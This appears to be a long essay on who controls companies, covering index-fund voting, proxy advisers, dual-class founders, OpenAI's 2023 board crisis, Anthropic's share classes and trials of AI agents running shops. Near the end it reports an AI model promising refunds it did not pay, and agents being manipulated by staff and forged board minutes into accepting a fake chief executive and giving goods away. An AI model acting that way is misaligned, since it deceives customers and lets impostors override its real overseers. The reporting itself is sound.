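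Index funds add a second separation to the one that Berle and Means described. A saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund shares in the gains and losses of 500 companies but cannot vote at any of them. If she switches to a rival's S&P 500 fund, her money will be in the same companies and a different manager will vote the shares. The manager votes at all 500 companies but bears almost none of the gains or losses. Fund managers could therefore have a great deal of power over companies while savers have none.

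Fund managers began voting routinely partly because of regulators. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees fund managers, traces the practice to a 1988 letter in which the US Department of Labor said that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them. The SEC applied the same idea to investment advisers in 2003. Most advisers, including those whose funds simply followed an index, came to promise to vote on everything.

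### A quarter of the votes

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three, manage most of the money in American index funds. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that their average combined stake in an S&P 500 company rose from 5.2 per cent in 1998 to 20.5 per cent in 2017. They cast an even larger share of the votes, about 25 per cent, because many other shareholders do not vote. If holders of 82 shares in every 100 take part, for example:

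20.5 ÷ 82 = 25%

In *Mirror Voting*, Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026) cite this research for the claim that the Big Three hold more than 25 per cent of the shares of most S&P 500 companies. They seem to have confused votes cast with shares held. In a summary of the study, also titled *Mirror Voting* (2026), they estimate that index funds of all kinds now cast roughly a quarter of the votes at the largest companies.

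The law professor John Coates warned in *The Problem of Twelve* (2018) that a dozen or fewer people would soon control most public companies. In 2017, Jan Fichtner, Eelke Heemskerk and Javier Garcia-Bernardo had shown that the Big Three, counted as one investor, were the largest shareholder in 88 per cent of S&P 500 companies. This is a strong position on the selection test, because a director whom all three oppose needs two-thirds of the remaining votes to win a majority.

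The Big Three do not always vote together, and they split over Engine No. 1's candidates at Exxon. From 2026, Vanguard has also divided its stewardship (its voting and its talks with companies) between two teams, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). Vanguard may therefore no longer vote all its shares as one block.

### What a better company is worth to a fund manager

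Bebchuk and Hirst worry less that index fund managers will use their votes to run companies than that they will hardly use them at all. Suppose a manager has $1 billion of its clients' money in one company and persuades the company to make a change that raises its value by 1 per cent. The clients gain $10 million. If the manager charges them 0.04 per cent a year, which is typical of a large index fund, it earns an extra $4,000 a year:

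$1,000,000,000 × 1% × 0.04% = $4,000

The manager cannot expect a company's improvement to attract new clients either, because rival funds that hold its shares gain too, as Gilson and Gordon had pointed out. An active manager can hold more of the company than her rivals do, but funds that follow the same index all gain equally.

The calculation slightly understates the reward, because the fee continues for as long as the money stays invested. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, it is worth about $80,000 today. A $100 billion stake in one of the largest companies would bring in $400,000 a year for the same improvement. Fund managers therefore have some reason to study the biggest companies closely but very little to study most others.

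Their spending fits this pattern. According to Bebchuk and Hirst's figures, reported by Hu and colleagues, BlackRock spent less than four working days and $5,000 a year on stewardship for each $1 billion it had in a company. Vanguard and State Street spent about half as much. A manager charging a fee of 0.04 per cent would recover the $5,000 within a year only if the spending raised the company's value by 1.25 per cent. Bebchuk, quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020), thinks the three managers give little attention to poor performance at the vast majority of companies that no activist has targeted.

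A fund manager can have a large effect with little work if it applies one rule to thousands of companies. In 2017 each of the Big Three began a campaign for more women on company boards, and they voted against directors at companies whose boards had none. Todd Gormley and four colleagues estimated in *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity* (2023) that these campaigns led American companies to add at least 2.5 times as many female directors in 2019 as in 2016. This is good evidence of power on Dahl's measure, because the boards did something they would otherwise have done much more slowly. It is also the kind of power one would expect from managers with these incentives, since they could see who was on a board without learning anything about the business.

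### Near-unanimous support for directors

Funds have to report their votes to the SEC every year. *Say-on-Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* adds up these reports for July 2024 to June 2025. The table shows how often the Big Three and five other managers voted in favour.

| Manager | Directors | Environmental proposals | Social proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | 96.6% | 0% | 0% |
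| BlackRock | 94.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| State Street | 89.2% | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Capital Group | 99.3% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Fidelity | 94.7% | 12.7% | 8.4% |
| T. Rowe Price | 90.2% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Nuveen | 88.3% | 47.8% | 31.0% |
| Dimensional | 87.6% | 1.5% | 0% |

Neither following an index nor managing other people's money by itself makes a manager support directors. Capital Group, which picks its own shares, backed directors more often than any of the Big Three, while State Street, one of the three, opposed more than one in ten. Morningstar's *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review* found that eight European managers voted against company managements more often than any of the American groups it studied.

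One explanation for the high support is that index funds monitor managers weakly. Davidson Heath and three colleagues found that index funds vote against managers on contentious questions such as executive pay less often than active funds do. According to IR Magazine's *US passives don't tackle contentious management issues, reveals research* (2019), they also looked at whether funds talked to managers or sold their shares, and concluded that index funds are weak monitors. Gormley and Kim, in *Index Funds Get a Bad Rap*, reply that such conclusions rest on unreliable comparisons and that index funds do not harm companies' governance or value. Their claim about value, even if correct, bears only on the benefit test.

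Another explanation is that shareholders agree with the board's choice of directors. Most directors stand unopposed at companies with no obvious problem, and a shareholder with complete power over the board might keep nearly all of them.

Fund managers might also get what they want in private and then vote for the directors who gave it to them. Vanguard talked to 642 American companies in 2025, about 16 per cent of those where it voted. In *Optional Shareholder Voting*, Iliev and Lowry (2026) studied votes on executive pay at 7,021 meetings between 2023 and 2025 and found that larger mutual fund groups supported company managers more often than smaller ones did. Among institutions that are free not to vote, such as hedge funds, the larger ones supported managers less often. Iliev and Lowry suggest that large mutual fund groups value access to a company's managers. The funds may want it to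 press for changes, or because they hope to manage the company's pension fund. Either motive would produce the same votes, but the first would mean that the funds have power over the managers, and the second would mean nearly the opposite.

*Information and Preferences in Shareholder Voting* (Barry, Pinnington and Zhao, 2025) explains that voting records are hard to interpret because investors with different aims can vote the same way. Shareholders see some of the same public information, and each may also consider what the others' votes imply about a proposal.

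*All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal* reports that a director is more than twice as likely to leave the board after an active fund votes against her as after an index fund does. The paper's explanation is that an active fund can threaten to sell, while an index fund has to keep its shares. Active funds may also be better at spotting directors who were about to leave anyway, but the result still suggests that counting votes overstates index funds' power.

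In February 2025 the SEC's staff made it riskier for investors to pressure companies privately. An investor that is not trying to influence who controls a company can file a short form, Schedule 13G, instead of the Schedule 13D that activists use. The staff said that an investor may lose the right to use the short form if it makes its support for directors conditional, even implicitly, on the company following its recommendations. It may still explain its views and how they affect its votes. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could say.

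If fund managers only listened in these meetings, the new guidance would have had little effect on them. The pause suggests that they, or their lawyers, thought some of their conversations could count as pressure, but it does not show that any such pressure worked.

### Owning all the competitors

Index funds hold shares in companies that compete with each other, and some economists think this raises prices. Suppose a fare cut would add $10 million to an airline's value and take $15 million from a rival's. A shareholder with 5 per cent of only the first airline would gain $500,000, but one with 5 per cent of both would lose $250,000 overall and so would prefer no cut.

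José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this idea in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They compared fares on American air routes over time and estimated that fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors. The deal changed how much the airlines' shareholders overlapped for reasons unrelated to air travel, and fares rose more on the routes it affected most.

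Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the result in 2022. Azar and colleagues' measure of common ownership combines data on who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. Dennis and colleagues found that the link with fares came from the market shares rather than the ownership data. Market shares are a poor guide to the effect of ownership because they depend partly on fares. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereal and also found that prices fitted a model of ordinary competition better than one in which firms take account of their shareholders' stakes in rivals.

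It is also unclear why an index fund manager would interfere with fares, because the $250,000 at stake in the example would change its fees by only $100 a year. Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz have proposed an explanation that requires no interference. They found that in industries with more common ownership, executives' pay depends less on their company's performance, and argued that executives who gain less from beating their rivals compete less hard.

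If that is right, common ownership could benefit shareholders at customers' expense without giving shareholders much power. Nobody has to tell an airline to keep its fares high if its managers are comfortable and no large shareholder pushes them to compete.

### Advisers without shares

Vanguard voted on 35,871 proposals at American companies in 2025. Most fund managers can't afford to research so many, so they buy advice from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, the two largest proxy advisers. These firms recommend how to vote and can cast the votes for their clients. In an earlier study, Iliev and Lowry found that some mutual funds almost always vote as ISS recommends. Daly complains that the advisers can influence companies without buying any shares.

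The influence of proxy advisers is easy to exaggerate. By Dahl's measure, an adviser has no power over a fund's vote against a director if the fund would have opposed the director anyway. Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan tried to allow for this in 2010 and estimated that an ISS recommendation moved 6 to 10 per cent of the votes. That is enough to decide a close election but not most others. Exxon easily won the vote on its move to Texas although both advisers opposed it. Edwin Hu, Nadya Malenko and Jonathon Zytnick found that when ISS and managers disagree, many more investors consistently side with the managers than with ISS.

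In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order asking the SEC to consider making proxy advisers register as investment advisers (NDTV Profit, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes*). He also asked whether fund managers who follow proxy advisers' recommendations on social or environmental questions might be breaching their duties to clients. In 2026 the SEC sued ISS, and in November a district court ordered the firm to hand over its voting data and the identity of the client behind each vote (Bloomberg, 2026). Such data could help show how many clients follow ISS's recommendations automatically.

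### Four ways to give up a vote

On 2 December 2026 the SEC published guidance saying that fund managers need not vote. A manager and its client can agree that the manager will not vote, will vote "abstain", will vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders (mirror voting), or will let the fund's investors choose (pass-through voting). The manager must fully disclose the arrangement and the client must consent (Almazora 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). The SEC does not require any manager to change, but it asks managers of index funds to consider whether voting fits what their clients want.

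None of these choices is neutral. Suppose index funds hold 25 of a company's 100 shares. Other shareholders vote 60 shares, 36 for a proposal that the board opposes and 24 against it. The proposal needs a majority of the shares present at the meeting.

| What the index funds do | For | Against | Abstain | In favour, as a share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 36 | 24 | 0 | 60% |
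| Abstain | 36 | 24 | 25 | 42% |
| Mirror the other votes | 51 | 34 | 0 | 60% |
| Vote with the board | 36 | 49 | 0 | 42% |

Abstaining defeats the proposal as surely as voting with the board does. Staying away does not defeat it, but can leave the meeting without a quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be present. If the other shareholders had voted only 45 shares instead of 60, a company that needed a majority present could not have held the meeting. Hu and colleagues estimate that about one meeting in ten would fall short if index funds stayed away. The SEC puts the figure at about 3 per cent, citing a working paper that the European Corporate Governance Institute published in September 2026. Abstaining avoids this problem because abstentions count towards the quorum.

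Mirror voting can create a quorum even when almost no active investors vote. Atkinson and Macey (2026), in *Mirroring the Market*, imagine a company in which active investors hold 50 shares and an index fund holds the other 50. The active investors vote one share in favour and do not vote the other 49. The fund copies that vote with all its shares, so 51 of the 100 shares are present and the proposal passes unanimously.

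Macey (2026), in *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets*, nevertheless supports mirror voting in general, because it leaves decisions to investors who have a view about the company. The INDEX Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest index fund managers mirror other shareholders' votes unless their funds' investors gave their own instructions.

Hu and colleagues estimated how much difference mirror voting would have made. They recalculated about 645,000 votes from 2005 to 2025 and found that only 12 results would have changed, compared with 1,996 if index funds had abstained. The figure of 12 is much less informative than it looks, because the researchers assumed that index funds had divided in the same proportions as the whole meeting instead of using the funds' actual votes. If 55 per cent of all votes were in favour, this assumption means that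 55 per cent of the index funds' votes and 55 per cent of everyone else's were in favour too. Having the funds copy everyone else then gives 55 per cent again, so almost nothing can change.

Their own paper includes an example of what this method misses. Out of 10 million votes, index funds cast 2.7 million for a director and 0.3 million against, while other shareholders cast 2.8 million for and 4.2 million against. The director wins with 55 per cent. With mirror voting, in which the funds copy the split among other shareholders, she would get 40 per cent and lose. Another abstract of the paper gives a looser estimate of fewer than half a per cent of outcomes, which could mean as many as 3,200. Funds publish their votes, so researchers could use them to settle the question.

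Past votes also cannot show how people would behave under a new rule, which is the subject of *House of Mirrors* (Lund and Talley, 2026). In the company with 60 active votes and 25 mirrored ones, each active vote would count as about 1.4 votes. An activist would therefore get more influence for its money, and a board would also gain influence if it had signed up small investors to a standing instruction like Exxon's. If those investors held 15 of the 60 actively voted shares, mirroring would raise the board's dependable support from 18 per cent of the votes to 25 per cent. Power would move from fund managers to whoever is best at collecting the remaining votes, and Means found in 1931 that this was usually the company's managers.

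### What savers chose when asked

Pass-through voting is the only one of the four arrangements that gives savers a say. They usually choose a general policy instead of voting on each question. Kerber (2025), in *Lazy investors unite! Vanguard confronts the 'rational apathy' challenge*, calculates that someone in an S&P 500 fund would otherwise face about 4,500 decisions a year.

In 2022, BlackRock began letting large clients choose how to vote the shares it held for them. Hu and colleagues report that clients with about a quarter of the eligible money had taken up the option. Fewer than 5 per cent of the individual investors BlackRock later invited did so.

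Vanguard's programme for individuals, Investor Choice, began in 2023. ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Adds $1.4T S&P Funds to Investor Proxy Program* (2025) reported that Vanguard was adding its S&P 500 funds, which held about $1.4 trillion, for 2026. The programme grew quickly after that. Vanguard's September 2026 report, *How Investors Vote*, counted 507,000 participants with $151.3 billion at the end of July, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier, according to Almazora. Nearly 22 million investors with nearly $4 trillion were eligible, according to Vanguard's *Investor Choice* page, so only about 2 per cent of them, with about 4 per cent of the money, had made a choice.

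In a survey of 914 investors for Vanguard in 2026, 85 per cent said it was important for fund managers to consider their preferences. But saying so takes no effort, and one saver's choice of voting policy has almost no chance of changing the result of a vote.

Of the money whose owners chose a policy, 38 per cent went to voting with the company's board, 28 per cent to the funds' own policy, and only 1 per cent to mirror voting, the option that Macey and the INDEX Act's sponsors favour. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar leaning towards managers in Vanguard's earlier trial. Hu and colleagues estimate that two shareholder proposals that passed in 2024 would have failed if the participants' choices had applied to all index fund money.

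These results give some support to the view that fund managers back directors because their investors want them to. The support is limited because the results are measured in dollars rather than people. The average participant had about $298,000 in the programme in 2026, up from about $110,000 in 2025, when some of the choices came from employers who run retirement plans. Younger investors, who usually have less money, were much more likely to choose policies focused on environmental and social issues, according to ESG Today's *Vanguard Finds ESG Voting Policy by Far the Most Popular Choice*.

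Savers can also choose only from the policies that Vanguard offers, so the fund manager keeps control of the agenda. The 38 per cent who chose the board account for only about 1.4 per cent of the eligible money. The owners of 96 per cent of the money made no choice, so Vanguard still decides how to vote their shares.

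## Founders, nonvoting shares and the control of AI companies, 2004 to 2026

At Alphabet and Meta, the founders own a small minority of the shares but hold a majority of the votes, so index fund managers could not remove a director even if every other outside investor joined them. Means would have classed both companies as controlled through a legal device, like Dodge Brothers and the Van Sweringen railroads. Such companies had become rare by the time of Larner's count.

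### Ten votes a share

Google, now part of Alphabet, first sold shares to the public in August 2004. The public's Class A shares had one vote each. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and other insiders kept Class B shares with ten votes each. Facebook, now Meta, went public in 2012 with the same arrangement. If a founder's shares have k votes each and everyone else's have one, the founder needs only this fraction f of the shares for a majority:

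f > 1 ÷ (1 + k)

With ten votes a share, 9.1 per cent is enough. Shares with no vote at all lower the requirement further. In 2014 Google gave its shareholders one new nonvoting Class C share for every share they held. It could then issue Class C shares to employees without reducing the founders' percentage of the votes. If a fraction n of all the shares have no vote, the founder needs:

f > (1 − n) ÷ (1 + k)

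Alphabet's *Form 10-K For the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports 5,438 million Class C shares, about 45 per cent of the total, so the stake needed for a majority of the votes at Alphabet is about 5 per cent of all shares. Page and Brin together have 52.7 per cent of the votes through Class B shares that make up about 6 per cent of all the company's shares. They also own Class C shares, which increase their claim on the profits.

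The shares represented at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 had 92.19 per cent of the company's votes. They comprised 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares. If that count includes every Class B share, the class has about 61 per cent of the votes and 13.5 per cent of the shares. Nearly all of it belongs to the founder, Mark Zuckerberg. A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts his voting power at more than 61 per cent.

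Zuckerberg can choose every one of Meta's directors, which refutes the claim that no shareholder of a large company has power. The other shareholders cannot stop him even when many of them agree. In 2025 a human rights proposal at Meta won only about 16 per cent of all the votes, although its supporters calculated, in a filing published by the investor coalition ICCR (2026), that it won more than 46 per cent of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's. At Alphabet's meeting in June 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote won about 31 per cent of the votes. Class B shares had about 65 per cent of the votes at the meeting, so if all of them opposed the proposal, about 87 per cent of the other votes supported it. On Dahl's measure, those outside shareholders had no power over the result.

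Zuckerberg is also Meta's chairman and chief executive, so one could describe his power as a manager's. Shareholder and managerial power are easier to distinguish at Alphabet. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai has run the company since. The founders kept their votes and their board seats, and can replace the directors who employ him. By the selection test they have power as shareholders, although no public conflict with Pichai has shown how they would use it.

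Founders often take their companies public with more than one class of share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had multiple share classes, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with multiple classes have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those in single-class technology companies have trailed by 2.4 points.

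These returns suggest that investors have not usually lost by accepting shares with weak voting rights. They do not show that unequal voting rights make companies better, because the founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand such rights. Three years is also a short period to judge by, since a founder may keep control for decades.

### Elon Musk and Tesla

Tesla has one vote per share, so Elon Musk needs other shareholders' support. He owned about 22 per cent of the company in early 2018, when the board offered him options on shares equal to 12 per cent of it. To earn all twelve parts of the award, Musk had to raise Tesla's market value to $650 billion and meet a series of targets for revenue or profit. The award could be worth about $56 billion. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother approved it with 73 per cent of the votes, and Tesla later met the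 targets.

Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued over Elon Musk's pay award. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Tornetta v. Musk* that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of the award, although he held far less than half the votes. Musk had close ties to the directors who were supposed to bargain with him, and Tesla's general counsel had been his divorce lawyer. McCormick also found that Tesla had misled shareholders by calling some of the directors independent, and she cancelled the award.

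Tesla put the same award to a second shareholder vote in June 2024. Shareholders approved it with about 72 per cent of the votes, again excluding those of Musk and his brother, and agreed to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. McCormick held that December that a vote after the trial could not undo her judgment. A year later the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award, reasoning that cancelling the options left Musk unpaid for six years of work. It gave Tornetta one dollar in damages.

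In November 2025 Tesla shareholders approved a second award to Musk of up to about 424 million shares, which he can earn in full only if the company's market value reaches $8.5 trillion. More than 75 per cent of the votes were in favour, although ISS and Glass Lewis both opposed the award. This time Musk could vote his own shares, about 15 per cent of the total. Excluding his votes, about 69 per cent were in favour if four-fifths of all shares were voted.

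The directors do not seem to have resisted Musk much, but the other shareholders could have voted no and did not. They may have thought he deserved the money, and they may also have feared losing him. He had said in January 2024 that he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25 per cent of its votes, and the company's chair warned before the 2025 vote that he might leave.

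Suppose investors believed that a company worth $1.4 trillion would lose a fifth of its value if its chief executive left. If he threatened to leave unless they approved his pay award, they might agree to almost any award that cost them less than $280 billion. Weber's test of whether an official can be replaced therefore matters as much as the number of shares. Musk's stake gives him a large block of votes, but his threat to leave works only because other shareholders think nobody else could do his job as well.

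Tesla's move to Texas also made it harder for shareholders to sue. A 2025 Texas law lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent of its shares, for anyone who sues on its behalf, and Tesla chose the maximum. Tornetta, who owned nine shares, would have needed roughly 100 million under that rule.

### Delaware's new definition of control

Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025, after several companies had left or threatened to leave. Its courts had closely reviewed deals between a company and its controlling shareholder unless independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders' votes had both approved them. Under the new law, Senate Bill 21, either approval is enough to avoid that review for most deals. A controlling shareholder who wants to buy out all the others still needs both.

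The law also narrows the definition of a controlling shareholder. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board now counts as one only with at least a third of the votes and enough power over the management to be in much the same position as a majority holder. Musk had about 22 per cent of Tesla in 2018, so he could not have counted as its controller under this definition, regardless of what a judge thought of his ties to the board.

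A fixed minimum makes the law easier to apply, but it also excludes evidence. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes may still dominate a company, as the du Ponts did at General Motors. The new rule changes who can win a lawsuit but does not reduce that kind of power.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back within five days, although its right to dismiss him was undisputed. OpenAI was then a business controlled by a nonprofit. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Investors and employees had claims on the business's profits but could not vote for the board.

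On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. By Sunday night the board had appointed its second interim chief executive.

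Microsoft could not vote against the directors, but on Monday it announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned, and said Microsoft had promised jobs for all OpenAI employees. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, was among those who signed. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

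| | Legal right | What it could do in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Dismiss Altman and choose his successor | Refuse to resign, and risk losing nearly all the staff |
| Microsoft | None over the board or chief executive | Hire the staff and supply the computers they needed |
| The employees | None over the board or chief executive | Leave together for an employer that wanted them |

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed with two new members. The old board got some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately return as directors, and Altman accepted an investigation. The law firm that conducted it concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

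Burnham's car managers could threaten a loss only until they could be replaced. OpenAI's board replaced Altman within hours, but it could not have replaced 700 employees even in months. Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable because they would lose much less by leaving. The episode is strong evidence that a right to select managers can fail, but weak evidence of shareholder power. Investors and employees had financial reasons to fight, but their power came from what they could withdraw or offer.

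### OpenAI's board after 2025

OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI said at the time that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation appoints all the business's directors and can replace them at any time. Microsoft therefore had a larger stake than the Foundation but could not choose the board, even with the support of every other investor.

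This arrangement would have satisfied Dodd more than Berle. It lets directors consider the public, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to make them do so. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) reported in *OpenAI files for IPO* that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a public offering. Because the filing is confidential, the public cannot learn from it what votes OpenAI's shares would carry.

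### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the company's five share classes, based on the revised prospectus.

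| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One each, with a combined limit of 49.9% | Yes |
| F, a single share | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
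| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

According to the prospectus, as Lichtenberg quotes it, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, mostly in nonvoting shares. A count of blockholders would list both among the most important owners, but neither can use those shares to vote for directors. Any power they have over the company is more likely to come from selling it computing.

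The seven founders' Class A shares and options were worth about $141 billion at the offer price, or roughly 9 per cent of the company on a fully diluted basis. Their control does not depend on these holdings, because the Class F share keeps 50.1 per cent of the votes however many shares they give away or the company issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With only three left, two of them could apparently direct a majority of the votes.

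Public shareholders do matter if the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, because the Class F votes are then generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, much like mirror voting. Even then, public shareholders cannot decide who fills the trust's four seats.

The trust could at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, rising to three over time or as the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement is meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones, so the trust renews itself much as Means's proxy committees did, though the trustees own no shares they could profit from.

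The right to fill most board seats does not always produce a majority of directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four seats was empty in October 2026, shortly before the offering. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management and cannot dismiss Amodei itself, so it has to work through the directors it appoints.

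Critics have also asked whether shareholders could overrule the trust. Before the offering, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees' Class E votes depend mostly on how many shares the employees have pledged to charity, and those votes expire with the founders' Class F share.

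The trust's position should become stronger after that. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, public shareholders will still face an obstacle because the board will then have staggered three-year terms, as Airgas's did.

For now, the trust's clearest power is to appoint directors who might vote to dismiss Amodei. The dismissal might not last if the other founders and the staff threatened to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

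## AI systems in management and in shareholder voting, 2014 to 2026

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but it still needed the company's staff. AI systems sold by OpenAI and Anthropic can now do some of the work of staff and managers at other companies. Under human supervision, an AI system may assign shifts, advise executives, or run a small business. It could also hold executive authority, meaning the power to commit a company to major decisions without anyone's approval. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as sending emails and placing orders. By late 2026, software was managing millions of workers and AI agents were running a few small businesses, but no large company had publicly given an AI agent executive authority.

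### Software that supervises workers

Davis (2026) reports in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* that the delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and about eight million drivers who are not employees. Platforms of this kind use software to hire, evaluate, pay and dismiss drivers. On ShiftKey, an app for hospital shifts, nurses compete for work by offering to work for less, so no ward manager has to bargain with them.

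DoorDash's software does the work of many supervisors, but the company's executives still have control because they set its goals and can change it. They may even have gained power, because a supervisor who thinks a pay cut is unfair can object or delay, while software normally applies the cut at once.

### From a simulated vending machine to a real one

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has run the best-known trials of AI-run businesses. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, began with a simulation called Vending-Bench, published in February 2025. In it, a model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee for its vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once, but its worst run ended with $476. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000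 in a newer version of the test, but Andon Labs reported that it had promised refunds and not paid them.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius, a version of Claude, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes instructions that described the model as the owner of a vending machine. Claudius legally owned nothing. It lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a loss.

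A second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools nearly eliminated loss-making weeks, and that the business opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic thought that making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers had helped. But IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that several changes came at once, so their separate effects can't be determined.

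One of those changes was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Fama and Jensen had argued that organisations protect themselves by having some people propose decisions and others approve them. Seymour Cash turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, while refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so the approver shared many of the proposer's weaknesses.

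The agents were also easy to mislead about who was in charge. While staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, one of them persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to reinstate Seymour Cash as chief executive. When Anthropic lent the system to The Wall Street Journal, reporters forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers. The agents eventually accepted the minutes, and the machine gave away its goods. By the selection test, Anthropic's staff held power because they could appoint and remove either agent, regardless of what the agents believed.

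### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses with human employees. An AI agent called Luna ran a shop, Andon Market, and another called Mona ran a café. Both agents advertised jobs, hired staff and ordered stock.

| Business | AI models | Results | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shops, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0 and 4.5 | A loss, then mostly profitable weeks | Checked purchases, delivered goods, filled shelves, undid bad deals |
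| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6, later Opus 4.8 | About $20,000 in revenue in five months; cash fell from $100,000 to $61,186 | Signed the lease, helped with permits, stocked shelves, carried out a dismissal |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | Google's Gemini, later an OpenAI model | $5,700 in sales by mid-May; fewer than ten purchases on most days by November | Made the food and drinks, pointed out ordering mistakes |

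The shop's losses are weak evidence about how well an AI system can manage. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the rent is $7,500 a month. Five months' rent therefore came to $37,500, nearly twice the revenue reported in etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI model cost about another $20,000. A human manager might have lost money there too, and Andon Labs had no similar human-run shop for comparison. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders had not expected the shop to be lucrative.

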